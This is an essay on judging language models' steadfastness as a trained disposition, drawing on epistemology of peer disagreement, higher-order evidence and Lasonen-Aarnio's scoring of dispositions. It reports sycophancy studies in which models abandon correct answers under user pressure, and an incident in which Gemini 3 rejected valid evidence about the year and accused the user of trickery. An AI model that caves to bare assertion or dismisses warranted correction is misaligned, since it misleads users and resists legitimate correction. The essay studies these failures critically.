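# Evaluating steadfastness as a trained disposition rather than as individual responses

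## Disagreement, holding firm and what can be judged

A challenge is a user's message that disputes a language model's answer, with or without a reason. The model can hold firm by keeping its answer, or give way by replacing it with another. Steadfastness is a model's tendency to hold firm after challenges. A critic can judge either a single response or the tendency behind it, which philosophers call a disposition, and the two judgements can differ. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and rational belief, have argued about which of the two we are really judging when we judge people's beliefs, and the same question now arises for language models.

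Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers Canberra. The user writes "Are you sure?", then "I'm pretty sure it's Sydney", and finally tells the model to just admit it. (The presenter Mikah Sargent tried these pushes on ChatGPT in TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026).) If the model keeps answering Canberra through all three, holding firm looks plainly right, and most people would call that a good response.

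Now suppose someone asks the same model for the capital of Turkey, and it answers Istanbul. The user sends the same three messages, with Ankara in place of Sydney, and the model sticks with Istanbul each time. Suppose too that the model consistently keeps its answer under this kind of pressure, whether the answer is right or wrong.

It is unclear what the model deserves praise for in the Canberra exchange. By holding firm, it kept a correct answer it had already given, as it would whenever its first answer happened to be true. It might deserve praise for judging the objection too weak to overturn a well-supported answer, but the Istanbul exchange suggests that it made no such judgment. That doesn't justify withdrawing the praise altogether, because "Are you sure?" is weak evidence about capitals, and ignoring it might be a decent habit for a model that is nearly always right about them.

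### Steadfast and conciliatory views

Philosophers usually study disagreement in the simplified case where neither side is better placed to be right. Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, counts two people as epistemic peers on a question if they know the same evidence and arguments and are equals in general virtues such as intelligence and freedom from bias. The standard example is David Christensen's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) retells. Friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly with a 20 percent tip. One does the sum in his head and gets 43 dollars each; another gets 45. The two have equally good records at such sums, and neither is unusually sharp or dull tonight. Christensen thinks the first friend should become much less sure of 43 and treat the two figures as about equally likely. Moving one's belief towards that of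 the person who disagrees is called conciliation.

The Equal Weight View requires substantial conciliation between peers who disagree. If one is 70 percent confident of a claim and the other 30 percent, both should move to 50. Its defenders compare people to thermometers. If two equally reliable thermometers read 75 and 72, the person holding the one that reads 72 can't sensibly trust it just because it is hers. They add a condition called Independence, on which any reason for discounting a peer's opinion must come from outside the dispute. Someone may discount a peer's answer because she has had too much wine, but not on the grounds that she got 45 and the answer is 43. Otherwise, anyone could dismiss a critic by repeating the reasoning being criticized.

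Steadfast views hold that one may keep a well-founded belief despite a peer's disagreement. Kelly challenges the supposed symmetry between the peers. Even if they are equally clever and equally informed, at least one of them weighed the evidence badly if they drew opposite conclusions from it, and how well someone has weighed the evidence surely bears on whether to credit their conclusion. The other person is still a peer, just as two chess players can be equally skilled even when one beats the other. Kelly also thinks that the number of dissenters is a weak basis for a belief, since a tyrant could change it by killing everyone on one side without affecting the strength of the arguments.

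Other steadfast philosophers appeal to evidence that a person can't share, such as an intuition. Richard Feldman replies that the peer has such evidence too, which restores the symmetry between them.

Both camps face cases that are hard to explain. Many people feel that the friend who got the restaurant sum right should lose confidence anyway, and Kelly later moved to a middle position on which the original evidence and the peers' opinions both count. Jennifer Lackey argues against the conciliators by imagining a colleague who flatly denies that 2 + 2 = 4, since it seems absurd to split the difference with him.

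On Kelly's original view, who is being reasonable typically depends on who has in fact weighed the evidence correctly. In the case of the two capitals, the model's firmness could therefore be reasonable about Canberra and unreasonable about Istanbul, although the model treated both challenges identically, so the habit itself is never evaluated.

A user is also rarely a known peer. The model may be far more reliable on geography than the user, or the user may live in Ankara and know the city well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these unknown cases, and suggests that someone who has no idea which side is better placed to judge should probably respond as they would to a peer. That wouldn't settle the matter for a model with good grounds to consider itself reliable on the topic.

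### Disagreement as higher-order evidence

If "Are you sure?" is evidence at all, it is evidence that something went wrong in producing the answer, not evidence about Australia. Philosophers call evidence about how well someone has reasoned "higher-order evidence."

The standard example of higher-order evidence involves no disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her reasoning is correct, and the readings support her conclusion to degree 0.99. Then she notices that her altitude puts her at serious risk of hypoxia, an oxygen shortage that impairs reasoning while leaving the reasoner feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this height are right only half the time. Her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the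 tank, but it still seems reckless for her to fly on over the Pacific.

Philosophers disagree about what the pilot should believe. Some say that her confidence must drop. Others say that the gauges still support the same conclusion and that she should keep believing it, perhaps while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support it, which is an odd state. Sophie Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield point out that for a thinker who always reasons perfectly, higher-order evidence of error is predictably misleading, since heeding it can only move her away from what the evidence supports. But a pilot who has made a mistake in the calculation may feel just as clear-headed as one who hasn't.

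A peer's disagreement, much like the altimeter, gives a person reason to suspect a mistake without showing her where it is. If Aisha ignores the warning and flies safely to Hawaii, she is in the same position as the model that kept Canberra as its answer. She was right, but she would also have ignored the warning if she had been wrong.

The entry on disagreement distinguishes the belief a person ends up with from her response to new information. In its example, a man who believes out of sheer bias that Japan is a totalitarian state sees film of some Japanese police beating protesters, and he goes on believing it just as strongly as before. His response was reasonable, because the film gave him no reason to doubt his belief, but the belief itself is as unreasonable as ever. Dispositional evaluation also assesses the disposition that produced the belief or response. The epistemologist Maria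 Lasonen-Aarnio has done the most to argue that some familiar criticisms of people like Aisha are really criticisms of their dispositions.

### What it means for a model to have a disposition

"Disposition" has a more definite meaning for a language model than for a person, and that meaning depends on how the model produces text. Claims about a person's dispositions can seem like guesswork about what they would have done.

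A language model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple computing units whose connections each carry a number called a weight. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, the network takes in some text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole reply. If $c$ is the conversation so far and the reply consists of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, then

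$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

The weights and the settings for picking tokens fix this number for every possible reply to every possible conversation, including conversations nobody will ever have. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) accordingly treats a model as a family of probability distributions over outputs, with the prompt selecting the distribution. It proposes reading "what would it have said if the prompt had been different?" as a question about the distribution for the other prompt. Running the model answers such questions, at least roughly.

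Holding firm therefore has a probability too. For a conversation $c$ that ends in a challenge, this probability, $h(c)$, is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that keep the original answer. If $h(c)$ is 0.7, ten reruns of the conversation will on average produce seven replies that hold firm and three that give way. A user who sees one reply that holds firm learns very little about how often the model gives way. This is why Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, regard a single response as one realization of a random variable, and insufficient to characterize the model. They recommend running the same prompt many times, each time in a fresh session, and studying how the responses vary.

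But rerunning one conversation estimates $h$ only for that conversation. The disposition is the pattern of $h$ across conversations with different questions, right and wrong first answers, and better and worse challenges. One model might hold firm 95 percent of the time whether or not it was right, and another 95 percent of the time when right but 40 percent when wrong. Rerunning the Canberra exchange, where the first answer was right, could never distinguish them. Some experiments remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, which leaves one reply per conversation, but that reply still shows only how the model behaves in that conversation.

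Training changes a model's weights, and so its pattern of responses, in two broad stages. Pretraining on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot using example conversations and, usually, a further step that favours the kinds of reply people ranked highly.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 saved versions of models from five families, before and after post-training. When a user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model, even at equal levels of certainty. Other researchers disagree about base models (Yao and colleagues cite one group that found small ones gave way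 about half the time), so it isn't settled where the tendency starts. But every version received the same questions and the same objection, so the difference in behaviour is hard to attribute to anything except the weights.

A model can have a disposition to hold firm without having a mind, just as a glass can be fragile without wanting to break. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have robust dispositions to act, but they do so as part of a larger question about whether the models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Steadfastness can be evaluated as a disposition without answering that larger question.

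### Giving way too easily and refusing correction

Most of the worry about models under challenge has been that they give in. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a UNESCO and University College London report in which 15 models were challenged on climate questions they had answered correctly. All 15 gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection.

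Sycophancy is better defined without reference to motive, as giving a user's view more weight than the support for it warrants. The word suggests flattery or a wish to please, and Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that it puts too much emphasis on pleasing the user. They told four leading models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and a user's false claim moved the answers by about the same amount either way.

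Shapira and colleagues judge whether a reply is warranted by the support available when the model gives it, regardless of what turns out to be true. Suppose a model says the capital of Turkey is Istanbul, then switches to Ankara when the user says only "it's Ankara". The new answer is true, but the switch was still sycophantic if a bare assertion was too little to justify it.

The opposite fault is refusing a correction that the evidence warrants, which researchers tend to call stubbornness. Gemini 3 did this in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day before its release, as Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reported. The model maintained that the year was 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles and images from 2025, it insisted that they were fabricated and that he was trying to trick it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini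 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. An evaluation that scored only resistance to pressure would have given the model full marks for this conversation.

Training a model to resist wrong suggestions can also make it less willing to accept correct ones. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to keep correct answers under pressure. On one fact-checking dataset, the trained model wrongly gave way 33 percentage points less often, but its rate of correcting wrong answers when shown good evidence fell by around 50 points. Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern between two commercial models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source such as a textbook, the rates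 were 27 and 98 percent. Half of the suggestions in that test were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so Opus 5 also rejected many valid corrections.

Challenging a model without giving a reason can still lead it to correct wrong answers. Lee (2026), *Room to Reconsider*, followed every answer from the small model Qwen3-4B with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When allowed a long reply, the model abandoned 14 percent of its right answers and corrected 43 percent of its wrong ones. When limited to 96 tokens, it abandoned 8 percent and corrected 12 percent. Tran (2026), *Not One Belief*, found that challenges without reasons unsettled right answers and rarely corrected wrong ones, but those models were giving short answers, so the two results may not conflict.

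A model that never changes its answer when a user disagrees keeps its wrong answers along with its right ones, while a model that always changes its answer gives up both. Neither disposition is desirable, and a single reply can't show which one a model has. This is a reason to evaluate the disposition itself, but philosophers developed dispositional evaluation for people, whose habits weren't designed. Does it also fit a system whose dispositions come from training? If so, what makes a disposition to hold firm a good one, especially if the model can't tell when it is right?

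## Lasonen-Aarnio's test for a good disposition

In *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2021) describes Lobelia, who is on holiday in the Pyrenees and practises on real forensic cases while her friends are out. One case requires her to weigh laboratory results against evidence from the crime scene, which is difficult, but she does it well enough to know that Penelope committed the crime. A friend who is a doctor specialising in expedition medicine then examines her. The doctor tells her that the altitude and her symptoms point to hypoxia, and that her conclusion probably came from bad reasoning that merely seemed fine to her. The doctor is wrong. People don't normally develop hypoxia at that altitude, which Lobelia doesn't know, and her reasoning was faultless. She continues to believe that Penelope did it.

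Many epistemologists would say that Lobelia's belief is no longer rational, and that she no longer knows who committed the crime. Her position is much like that of Aisha, the pilot, except that Aisha's altitude really did put her at risk of hypoxia. Lobelia was never at risk, which makes it harder to say what she has done wrong.

### Why the usual standards don't fault Lobelia

Lobelia's belief is hard to fault as unreliable. A belief is reliable if the process that produced it mostly produces true beliefs. Competent assessment of forensic evidence is such a process, and Lobelia had finished hers before the doctor spoke.

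Another standard is safety. A belief is safe if the person couldn't easily have held a relevantly similar belief that was false. Lasonen-Aarnio (2010), in *Unreasonable Knowledge*, argued that beliefs like Lobelia's can stay safe. In her example, Suzy looks at a red object in ordinary light, then hears from a trustworthy authority that trick lighting would make an object of any colour look red. The authority is mistaken, and Suzy keeps her belief. She couldn't easily have got the colour wrong when she looked, and merely keeping a belief doesn't add a new way of getting it wrong.

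A defender of safety might reply that Suzy is now using a new and bad method, trusting her eyes despite evidence that they are deceiving her. Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that this would be a bad method in general, but thinks a bad method can produce safe beliefs in the right surroundings. Someone whose barometer is accurate only at low pressure can safely rely on it if she uses it only high in the mountains.

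The doctor's testimony seems to have no more bearing on who committed the crime than Aisha's altitude had on her fuel, which makes it hard to say that Lobelia's evidence no longer supports her conclusion. In *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, Whiting imagines a detective whose assistant tells him it would be irrational to believe the butler innocent. This isn't evidence that the butler is guilty, since the assistant might add that believing him guilty would be irrational too.

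In *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*, Smithies gives a stricter argument for cases like the pilot's, where the conclusion follows deductively from distances and fuel readings. If those premises entail that there is enough fuel, they still entail it after we add that hypoxia has muddled the pilot's thinking. Hypoxia doesn't make the readings less probable either. The argument doesn't apply directly to Lobelia, because her forensic evidence doesn't entail that Penelope is guilty, but it does cast doubt on the claim that warnings about someone's reasoning always work by weakening their evidence.

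To explain what is wrong with Lobelia's belief, Lasonen-Aarnio looks at the dispositions Lobelia shows by keeping it. She doesn't rule out that a theory of knowledge or justification could explain the fault. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Feasible*, Lasonen (2026, the same author under a shorter name) calls the approach "feasibilism" and extends it from beliefs to moral choices.

### How the test works

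On this approach, a belief deserves a positive evaluation if it comes from the best dispositions the person could feasibly have shown in her situation, or from dispositions that are nearly as good. Forming a belief and keeping it can involve different dispositions, so an evaluator has to look at both. Lobelia formed her belief in an exemplary way, so the evaluator still has to assess the disposition she showed when she kept it after talking to the doctor. It can be hard to say exactly which disposition that was.

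Finding fault with a disposition is different from blaming the person. If Lobelia had grown up in a community that taught dogmatism as a virtue, she might be blameless, but her disposition would be just as bad.

The evaluator begins by choosing what counts as success. Someone who believes purely because of the odds that her lottery ticket will lose shows a good disposition if success means believing what is true. If success means knowledge, her disposition may be poor, because many philosophers think she can't know from the odds alone that she will lose.

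Next, the evaluator considers other situations in which the same disposition would show itself, holding some features of the actual situation fixed and varying others. In Lobelia's case, it is natural to hold fixed that a certain kind of expert gives her a certain kind of warning about her own mind, and to vary whether the warning is correct. These situations are the relevant cases, and more normal cases can get more weight.

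Lasonen-Aarnio argues against giving the most weight to the cases most similar to the actual one, because the actual case may itself be abnormal, as Lobelia's is. In the cases most similar to hers, she is in the same hut at the same harmless altitude and the doctor makes the same mistake, so ignoring the doctor would look like an excellent habit, even though experts who diagnose hypoxia are normally right. The same reasoning can also count in a person's favour. Someone who mistakes a very realistic fake tree for a real one has a false belief, but she may have formed it in a good way, because such fakes are rare and trusting her eyes normally gives her knowledge.

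The disposition then gets a score, which is a weighted average. If $r_i$ is the weight of case $i$, and $V_i(D)$ is the value of the belief or choice that disposition $D$ leads to in that case, the score is

$$S(D) = \sum_i r_i V_i(D), \qquad \text{where } \sum_i r_i = 1.$$

Only the value of the belief or choice itself goes into this sum, and any later effects are left out.

A low score isn't always a fault, because the evaluator compares it with the scores of the feasible alternatives. What is feasible depends mainly on how human minds work, with some idealisation, so tiredness and prejudice don't lower the standard. A person who reasons badly because she is exhausted may have an excuse, but she hasn't shown a good disposition. An alternative must also lead to some response to the question. Lobelia could feasibly scratch her head, but that wouldn't be a view about Penelope.

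### Seat belts, knots and telling the cases apart

The ideal disposition for Lobelia would be to ignore warnings about her reasoning only when they are mistaken. Lasonen-Aarnio argues that no ordinary human being could have it, and she compares it to being disposed to wear a seat belt only on journeys that end in a crash. Nobody can respond to a crash that hasn't happened yet. So if we see someone drive off without a belt, we know that her disposition, whatever it is, would also leave her without one in some crashes. We can criticise her without knowing whether she is reckless or just forgetful when distracted. We also don't need to calculate scores, because a belt helps a great deal in a crash and does no significant harm otherwise.

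Climbers learn to check their harnesses and knots every time before relying on them. Checking only the badly tied knots would be more efficient, but a climber can't do that, because she would already have retied any bad knot she noticed. The second check is meant to catch mistakes she has missed, often because altitude or fatigue has dulled her mind.

Lobelia has the same difficulty. If she really had hypoxia and had botched the case, her reasoning would still seem fine to her, and the same disposition would still lead her to dismiss the doctor. If most people would find it almost impossible to ignore a doctor in this way, Lobelia is unusual, but probably because she is overconfident or because she seizes on an early conclusion and stops listening, which are also bad dispositions.

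Lasonen-Aarnio allows that Lobelia might know that the doctor is wrong. Lobelia could reason that someone with hypoxia would very probably have picked the wrong culprit, and that since she has picked the right one, she probably doesn't have hypoxia. If she knows that Penelope did it, she knows both premises. But if she had hypoxia and had wrongly accused Penelope, she could go through the same argument and find it just as convincing. So Lobelia could know that she is in a good case without being disposed to respond differently in good cases and bad ones.

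We can test a language model for discrimination in this second sense. A model discriminates if it gives up its answers more often when they are wrong than when they are right, whether or not it has any information about its own accuracy. If it keeps right and wrong answers equally often, it doesn't discriminate, even if its network somehow encodes the fact that Canberra is the correct answer.

### Scoring retention against suspension

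A disposition can be good even if it doesn't discriminate between cases. Wearing a seat belt on every journey, for example, is a good habit. Lasonen-Aarnio therefore compares two dispositions that Lobelia could have after the warning: keeping her belief (retention) or giving it up without adopting another (suspension). With either disposition, she would do the same thing whether the doctor was right or wrong.

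The relevant cases fall into three classes. In the first, Lobelia reasoned well, her belief is true, and the warning is mistaken. In the second, she reasoned badly but happened to reach the truth. In the third, her belief is false. The size of each class depends on facts such as how often experts are wrong, so it is the same for both dispositions.

Lasonen-Aarnio leaves the values as letters, but a made-up example shows how the comparison works. Suppose keeping a true belief is worth 1, keeping a false one −2, and suspending always 0. She imagines that the expert is right in 90 percent of the relevant cases, and that bad reasoning rarely leads to the truth. The third column of the table fits those assumptions. The fourth is for a much weaker warning, in which Lobelia learns only that there was a 10 percent chance she had hypoxia by the time she formed her belief.

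| Relevant cases | Value of keeping the belief | Share after the expert's diagnosis | Share after the weaker warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well reasoned and true | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| Badly reasoned but true | 1 | 15% | 2% |
| False | −2 | 75% | 8% |

After the expert's diagnosis, retention scores

$$0.10(1) + 0.15(1) + 0.75(-2) = -1.25,$$

which is worse than the 0 for suspension. After the weaker warning, it scores

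$$0.90(1) + 0.02(1) + 0.08(-2) = 0.76,$$

so Lobelia should keep her belief. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks it a very good result that weak warnings can leave a belief in place. There is nearly always some chance that we have reasoned badly, and we shouldn't spend our lives second-guessing ourselves.

There is a general rule behind these results. Let $v$ be the value of a true belief, $d$ the cost of a false one, and $f$ the share of relevant cases in which the belief is false. Retention beats suspension when

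$$(1-f)v - fd > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad f < \frac{v}{v+d}.$$

With $v = 1$ and $d = 2$, Lobelia should keep her belief only if it is false in fewer than a third of the relevant cases. The limit is below a half whenever the badness of a false belief outweighs the value of a true one, so Lasonen-Aarnio can say, without choosing numbers, that suspending judgment is better if the belief is false in at least half of the cases.

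How bad an error is can also depend on the practical stakes. Lobelia is only practising, but suppose a court were waiting for her opinion and a false belief carried a penalty of 20. The limit would fall to 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent, so even the weaker warning, with 8 percent false cases, would make suspension better.

The verdict on Lobelia is less secure for questions with only two possible answers, because someone who reasons badly will often be right by chance. Suppose that she again reasons badly in 90 percent of cases, but reaches the truth in half of those. Her belief is then false in 45 percent of cases. That is still too often for retention to be the better policy if a false belief scores −2, but if it scores −1.1, the limit is about 48 percent and retention is slightly better.

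So far we have assumed that every true belief has the same value. Some philosophers think that knowledge is worth more than a belief that is merely true, and on any plausible view Lobelia doesn't have knowledge when she reaches the truth through bad reasoning. Let $k$ be the value of knowledge, $t$ the value of a true belief that isn't knowledge, and $g$ and $b$ the shares of well-reasoned and badly reasoned true beliefs. Retention then scores $gk + bt - fd$.

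If knowledge is worth 1 and a lucky true belief is worth nothing, the scores in the two examples become −1.40 and 0.74, so both verdicts stay the same. In closer cases, the lower value for lucky beliefs can change the verdict. Suppose that 40 percent of cases are well reasoned and true, 30 percent are badly reasoned but true, and 30 percent are false. Retention scores 0.1 if all true beliefs are worth 1, but −0.2 if lucky ones are worth nothing. An evaluator who gives lucky beliefs no value therefore needs to know how many of the true beliefs were lucky, as well as the share of false cases.

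### Caution and lucky gambles

A policy of suspending judgment after every serious warning will sometimes make Lobelia give up a true belief, as it would have done in the hut. Lasonen-Aarnio's *Perspectives and Good Dispositions* (2024) defends this kind of caution with a well-known case called Miners. Floodwater is rising, and ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts. You have no idea which one, and you have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. If you block the shaft they are in, all ten survive, but if you block the other, they all drown. If you do nothing, both shafts will fill halfway and exactly one miner will die.

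Suppose you block the first shaft and the miners happen to be in it. You have saved all ten, and no other choice could have done better. But you couldn't have been disposed to pick whichever shaft held the miners, because you had no evidence of where they were. In about half of the relevant cases, the same way of choosing would kill everyone. Blocking one shaft saves five miners on average, while leaving both open saves nine. If the value of a choice is the number of lives saved, the best feasible disposition therefore leads you to leave both shafts open, even though you know in advance that this isn't the best choice.

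Many philosophers would reach the same verdict by saying that you should maximise expected value, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each is on your evidence. This calculation also gives 5 and 9, so it isn't obvious why we need to talk about dispositions.

Lasonen-Aarnio replies by describing a second disaster. Last night you worked out the expected values of three actions for exactly this accident, but you have forgotten part of the result and have no time to redo the calculation. You remember that one of A and B has an expected value of 10, the other has 0, and C has 9. It seems right to choose C, although you know that C doesn't maximise expected value. You could follow the rule to maximise expected value only by luck, as you could pick the right shaft only by luck. A defender could restrict the rule to ideal agents who never forget a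 calculation, but then it would be no use for judging people like us.

A good disposition doesn't guarantee credit for success. If you could phone the miners and ask where they were, you could save all ten by a method that works wherever they are, and the rescue would be to your credit. But someone on a ship in a storm may be able to do nothing better than throw a life raft into the sea and hope. Lasonen-Aarnio evaluates that choice positively, but it would still be luck if the raft reached a survivor.

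### Can Lobelia know and still deserve criticism?

Criticising Lobelia for believing that Penelope did it may seem unfair if she still knows it. Smithies holds that whenever you know something, you may rationally believe it and use it as a premise in your reasoning. He finds it grossly irrational for the pilot to continue after the warning, and concludes that the pilot must no longer have known there was enough fuel. By the same reasoning, if Lobelia deserves criticism for her belief, she no longer knows that Penelope did it.

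Lasonen-Aarnio says Lobelia has "unreasonable knowledge". She thinks we need to assess separately how well things went on one occasion and how well a person is disposed to do in general. She gives the example of a mountaineer who makes the first ascent of a difficult route on Annapurna by carrying no spare gas and turning back very late. With a heavier bag she couldn't have climbed the hardest part, so her bad practice helps to explain her success. The ascent is a real achievement, but we can still criticise her, given that she wants to climb many more mountains.

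Something similar can happen with a method of forming beliefs. Consider the method of believing whatever you see to be so, even when you have evidence that your eyes can't be trusted. It never leads to a false belief when you really follow it, because you can't see that something is so unless it is so. But if you adopt this method, you will also believe things that you only seem to see, and the evidence against your eyes will often be correct. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that it is a good method but a bad one to adopt. She also has an explanation for why so many philosophers think that Lobelia's knowledge disappears. In ordinary cases people know things because they have good dispositions, so we get used to treating bad dispositions as a sign that knowledge is missing.

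This explanation is plausible, but as Smithies points out, it is still strange to tell Lobelia that she shouldn't believe Penelope is guilty if she knows it. Lobelia seems to face two standards that she can't meet together, since she can either keep her knowledge or show a good disposition. Whiting notes that philosophers who add a further standard in this way are moving towards dualism, the view that "rational" stands for two different things. Dualism might be true of cases like Lobelia's, but it is a drawback for anyone who hoped for a single verdict.

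The scoring doesn't depend on whether Smithies is right about this. Lasonen-Aarnio assumes that Lobelia keeps her knowledge because that assumption makes it harder to show that suspension is better. If the warning destroys her knowledge, keeping a well-reasoned belief is worth no more than before, so retention scores no better. For the same reason, one can score a language model's disposition by how often it ends up with true answers, without deciding whether the model knows anything.

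### Choosing the relevant cases

Lasonen-Aarnio says that what counts as relevant can shift with the evaluator's focus, and she approves of this. But it could also let an evaluator choose the verdict in advance. Suppose someone who wants to defend Lobelia counts only warnings of hypoxia given in huts at her altitude. People don't normally develop hypoxia there, so most of those warnings are mistaken. If her belief is false in fewer than a third of these cases, she was right to ignore the doctor on the values used earlier.

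Part of the answer is that the evaluator chooses only the question. Once we have agreed to consider expert diagnoses of hypoxia in general, how often they are right is a matter of fact. Lasonen-Aarnio makes a similar point about the worry that it might be a fluke which disposition comes out best. The meaning of the word "table" depends on how people use it, and they could easily have used it slightly differently, but it is no fluke that the word means what it does. This answers the worry about flukes, but the evaluator can still pick a convenient question. Lasonen-Aarnio also doubts that any theory in epistemology can avoid every version of this problem. For example, someone who judges beliefs by their reliability has to decide how broadly to describe the process that produced them.

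Her examples suggest a further restriction, although she offers only a toy model of relevance and doesn't state it as a rule. In them, the features that vary are ones the person can't respond to, such as where the miners are or whether the doctor's diagnosis is correct. If evaluators always had to vary such features in their normal proportions, Lobelia's defender couldn't hold fixed that the altitude is harmless, because Lobelia has no idea that it is.

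The verdict depends on the person being evaluated as well as the evaluator, as two more characters in Lasonen-Aarnio's paper illustrate. Rezi is a sleep-deprived junior doctor whose reasoning occasionally fails without her noticing. Neuroscientists who are almost never wrong mistakenly tell her that it has just failed, but she keeps her diagnosis. Logan makes a valid deduction and then gets misleading testimony that the rule she used is invalid. She also keeps her conclusion, because correct logic is so ingrained in her that she can't reason any other way.

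Both women ignore strong evidence that they have made a mistake, but Lasonen-Aarnio criticises only Rezi. Rezi's stubbornness would also make her keep diagnoses she had reached through faulty reasoning. Logan's disposition is to follow valid rules, which would lead her to reason correctly in the other relevant cases too. Even if most people who reject expert advice about logic are wrong, this does not count against Logan's disposition, because those people mostly lack it and only cases in which the same disposition shows itself count towards the score.

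Anyone who tests a language model has to make this kind of choice when picking the conversations. A model that never gives way will get a perfect score if its first answer is always correct, and the worst possible score if its first answer is always wrong. A score for holding firm therefore means little unless we know what share of the challenged answers were wrong, and whether that share is normal for the conversations we care about.

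## When the response and the disposition deserve different verdicts

A response can be much better or worse than the score of the disposition that produced it would suggest. In *Epistemological Ambivalence*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson describes a mathematician who has just proved a surprising theorem. She shows the proof to several distinguished senior colleagues, who all tell her that it contains a subtle fallacy. She can't quite follow their explanations. The proof is valid, and the only mistake is in their objections. She puts the criticism out of her mind and keeps believing the proof because she clearly understands how it works.

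Williamson suggests that the mathematician may know her proof is valid. If so, she knows it only because she tends to ignore criticism from well-qualified people, whereas a more open-minded mathematician would have given up the true belief. In many other cases, her tendency to ignore such criticism will lead her into error.

### Local and global failure

Williamson calls a defect in a single belief a local failure and a defect in the system that produces beliefs a global failure. He compares the system to a communication line meant to deliver whatever signal someone sends. If interference garbles one message on an otherwise good line, the failure is local. The line fails globally if it is too prone to noise or hardly ever delivers anything. A signal can also come out right by accident, for example if lightning scrambles a message and a second strike happens to restore it. Williamson still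 counts that signal as noise, just as he counts a true belief that falls short of knowledge as a local failure.

A good disposition can even guarantee that it will fail in some individual case. A scholar carefully checks every claim in a long book, then warns in the preface that the book must still contain errors. Since he believes both the warning and everything else in the book, at least one of his beliefs is false. He could avoid this only by adopting a worse habit, refusing to believe claims he has researched thoroughly.

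For a language model, we can use a simpler standard and call a response good if it leaves the model with a correct answer. Suppose a careful model keeps its answers when a user merely contradicts them but gives them up when the user quotes a reference work, while a stubborn model never changes its answers. Suppose also that reference works are nearly always right about capitals, and that the careful model's disposition is the best feasible one. The two models can then produce all four combinations of good or bad response and good or bad disposition.

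| Disposition | Response | Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The user says "I'm pretty sure it's Sydney", and the careful model keeps Canberra. |
| Good | Bad | The user quotes an atlas with a misprint that makes Sydney the capital, and the careful model switches to Sydney. |
| Bad | Good | The user quotes the same misprint, and the stubborn model keeps Canberra. |
| Bad | Bad | The user quotes an atlas that correctly gives Ankara, and the stubborn model keeps Istanbul. |

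The careful model's switch to Sydney isn't sycophantic, because an atlas is good evidence about capitals, but the answer is still wrong. The stubborn model gets the right answer, but it would have rejected a correct atlas too.

A bad disposition can also succeed by being too timid. A model that gives way to everyone will correct its answer from Istanbul to Ankara as soon as a user objects. Williamson's example is a brain in a vat too paralysed by doubt to form any view about whether it is one. It avoids a false belief, but the same paralysis will often stop it from learning things it urgently needs to know.

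### An excuse or a justification?

Williamson's *Justifications, Excuses, and Sceptical Scenarios* describes three norms that can help us decide how to criticise the careful model for answering Sydney. Heil (2022), in *Finding Excuses for J=K*, illustrates them with promises. The basic norm is to keep your promises. A secondary norm is to be the sort of person who keeps promises, which means having a general disposition to keep them. A tertiary norm is to do what such a person would do in your situation, whether or not you are one. The last two matter because following them usually leads people to keep their promises.

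Williamson thinks the basic norm for belief requires knowledge. In Heil's example, Mary sees a piece of jewellery in a museum and believes it is Victorian, but the museum has heard that thieves are coming and has put out an indistinguishable fake. Mary does what someone with a general disposition to have knowledge would do, but her belief is false. On Williamson's account, she isn't justified, because a justified belief would comply with the norm. She has an excuse, which lessens her blame for breaking it.

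The careful model would have the same kind of excuse for answering Sydney. Probably no one should blame a language model for a wrong answer, but the distinction is still useful. Although the misprint means the answer should be corrected, it is a poor reason to want a model that distrusts atlases.

Many philosophers find it more natural to say that Mary's belief is justified, though false. In *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, Dykstra (2023) recounts Williamson's reply, which uses the case of Connie. Connie is disposed not to believe contradictions, but a device scrambles her working memory and she comes to believe that 179 both is and isn't prime. She still has her general disposition, so whatever she believes is trivially what someone with that disposition would believe in her situation. She therefore complies with the tertiary norm. Since her belief clearly isn't justified, complying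 with the norm can't be enough for justification.

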